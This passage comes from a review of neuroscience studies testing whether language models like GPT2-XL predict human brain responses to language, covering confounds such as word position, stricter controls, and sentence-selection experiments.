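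Hadidi and colleagues later extended the test to all three data sets and found the same for untrained models. For the trained GPT2-XL, word position, word rate (the number of words in each brain sample) and fixed word vectors accounted for over 85% of the score on passages, and word position alone accounted for over 80% on single sentences. Position and word rate accounted for nearly 100% on the stories, but this means little because GPT2-XL barely predicted those responses. Three other language models gave similar results.

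The match may still have something to do with language even where fixed word vectors and word position account for it. Fixed word vectors represent word meanings. Word position may stand in for something linguistic because, in the electrode data, activity builds up over a sentence as people construct its meaning. But given the controls, these recordings contain little evidence that the brain combines words in context as GPT2-XL does.

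They also concern only small data sets, with five or ten people each. In an open review of the work, Nastase (2025, *Open reviews*) agrees about the leak but warns against extending the criticism to the whole field. Most of the studies he checked had used proper splits. Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King found the correlation with next-word prediction in fMRI from 100 people and magnetic recordings from 95, and Antonello and Huth found it with hours of natural speech. The correlation is therefore probably real in richer data. But this supports only the first half of the argument for prediction, since the German example shows that many other explanations fit the same correlation.

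### Stricter controls on natural speech

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied much stricter controls to larger recordings. The data came from electrodes in ten people watching films and nine listening to a podcast, and from magnetic sensors around the heads of 11 people listening to stories. Jia tested six models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters.

Each comparison had to pass four tests. First, the model had to predict responses better than simple features and better than the best of several controls. These controls included random features with the same smoothness over time, the model's own features shifted in time, and features computed from shuffled words. Second, the model's pattern of success across brain sites had to resemble the brain's own pattern. Third, removing a particular kind of information, such as how surprising each word was, had to reduce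 the accuracy of the matching predictions most. Fourth, the result had to be reasonably close to the agreement between brain recordings.

None of the 146 combined comparisons passed any of the four tests. The procedure could detect a signal that Jia planted in simulated data. In real brain recordings, comparisons between repeated sessions from the film data passed the pattern test, but comparisons between different podcast listeners did not.

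Jia presents this as a limit on what prediction scores can prove, not as a finding that models and brains are unrelated. The models were small, 134 of the 146 comparisons came from the magnetic recordings, and the controls may have removed genuine language signals. The last concern is serious because features computed from shuffled words still contain the words. Comparing the model with the best control also puts the model at a disadvantage, since a model and eight controls that were equally good and differed only by chance would put the model first one time in nine. Only 35 of the 414 prediction scores were above zero before any comparison with controls, so this analysis was poor at finding even the ordinary predictions that other studies report.

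A month later, Jia (2026) tested eight models on the same three sources in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*. This time, the models predicted responses better than the controls did in 67 of 432 comparisons in the electrode data. They still failed the test of patterns across brain sites, and removing one kind of information still had no sufficiently specific effect. Together, the two analyses support the claim that models predict some responses better than simple controls do, but not the claim that models and the brain share a way of processing language.

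### Sentences that raise or lower the response

Tuckute and colleagues tested a model's predictions in a way that rules out most of these confounds. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in a scanner, and the researchers fitted a model to predict the average response of the left-hemisphere language network from GPT2-XL's activity. They then used the fitted model to search about 1.8 million sentences for 250 that should produce the strongest responses and 250 that should produce the weakest. The strong-response group included "Turin loves me not, nor will," and the weak-response group included "We were sitting on the couch."

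Three new people read these sentences mixed in with the original 1,000. The sentences chosen to drive the network produced a response 86% higher than the original sentences, and those chosen to suppress it produced a response 98% lower. In a different design with four more people, the responses were 13% higher and 57% lower. Predicted and measured responses to individual sentences correlated at 0.43, against an estimated ceiling of 0.62.

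Both the people and the chosen sentences were new, so no responses could leak from training to test. The original sentences were all six words long and did not form passages, so sentence length and place in a passage are unlikely explanations. This is the strongest evidence that language models capture something real about the network, just as images designed to drive V4 were the strongest evidence in vision.

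The models may be capturing something fairly simple. The language network responded more to sentences that were improbable, ungrammatical or implausible. Across the original 1,000 sentences, improbability correlated with the response at 0.30. The fitted model's predictions in new people also correlated at 0.30, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the first used responses averaged over more people. A brain that makes predictions should respond more strongly to surprising sentences, but so should a system that simply works harder on odd ones. The fit also stayed good when Tuckute and colleagues replaced GPT2-XL with BERT, which learns to fill in missing words using the context on both sides. Success in controlling the network is therefore not specific evidence for next-word prediction either.

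### Evidence from training, timing and selective units

Comparing the same model at different stages of training avoids differences in architecture. *Language models resemble more than just language cortex* describes a November 2025 paper by researchers at EPFL, MIT and Georgia Tech, who found that the match with the language network changes considerably as a model trains. Hadidi and colleagues cite a related result from Caucheteux and King, in which a model's fit to brain data eventually stops tracking how well it predicts the next word. If prediction were the brain's own objective, the two would probably rise together for longer. The match may instead depend on what a model learns early, such as vocabulary and grammar, and not on the knowledge of the world that later training adds.

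The amount of text a model needs also matters, because children hear far less language than large models read. Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) reported in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* that models matched brain responses well after an amount of training that a child could plausibly get. But they split their training and test data randomly, and a model that uses only closeness in time, with no training on text, scores about as well on the same passages.

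Other findings are harder to attribute to leaks or sentence length:

- In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025), the order of a model's layers followed the order in which brain responses unfolded after each word. Larger models and longer contexts made both this ordering and the overall match stronger.
- Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that the match survives a reduction in the number of model dimensions and appears only in models trained on human language.
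- *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, describes units in language models that respond selectively to language. Removing them harms performance on language tests far more than removing random units does, and they match the human language network better.

The second finding is evidence that architecture is not the whole explanation. The third resembles the finding of a separate face system in vision networks and has the same weakness, because networks and brains may divide tasks similarly without carrying them out in similar steps.

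*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* reports that the brain responses GPT-2 XL failed to explain mostly involved social and emotional understanding and physical common sense. Further training on these topics improved the model's match to brain responses. This is consistent with the idea that the gap reflects experience that people have but text conveys poorly, though the study used only stories.

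### Which view language supports

The case for next-word prediction as an explanation of the language network is weak. Models trained to fill in gaps fit the brain about as well as models trained to predict the next word, so the evidence hardly favours one objective over the other. It better supports a broader optimisation explanation, that the language network resembles these models because both have learned language well. Training on human language improves the match, and models that use context fit better than fixed word vectors in all three data sets that Hadidi and colleagues re-examined. But having learned language well is a very general account of a brain area that processes language.

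The similarity among models is some evidence for universality. Networks with different designs and objectives reach similar scores, which suggests that they share whatever the brain responses reflect, and Hosseini's later work on stimuli where models agree supports the same conclusion. But part of what they share may be as basic as word meaning and word position. All of the models also learned from text that people wrote about things that matter to people. Their likeness to the brain could come from that common source, which would fit the Umwelt hypothesis, rather than from a representation that any capable system would reach.

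Researchers would need models with the same architecture, size and training text to separate the effects of different training objectives, such as predicting the next word, filling in gaps, translating or restoring the order of sentences. They could then use the existing method of Tuckute and colleagues to search for sentences for which these models predict opposite brain responses, and present those sentences to new people. The recordings should also include many hours of natural speech from each person, with whole stories held out for testing. The models' predictions should be compared with predictions based on another person's brain responses. If the next-word models consistently predicted brain responses best after controls for position, word rate and word meaning, that would support prediction as an explanation. If all the objectives did equally well even on the selected sentences, researchers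 would have to vary the training text, for example by comparing models trained on speech to children with models trained on computer code.
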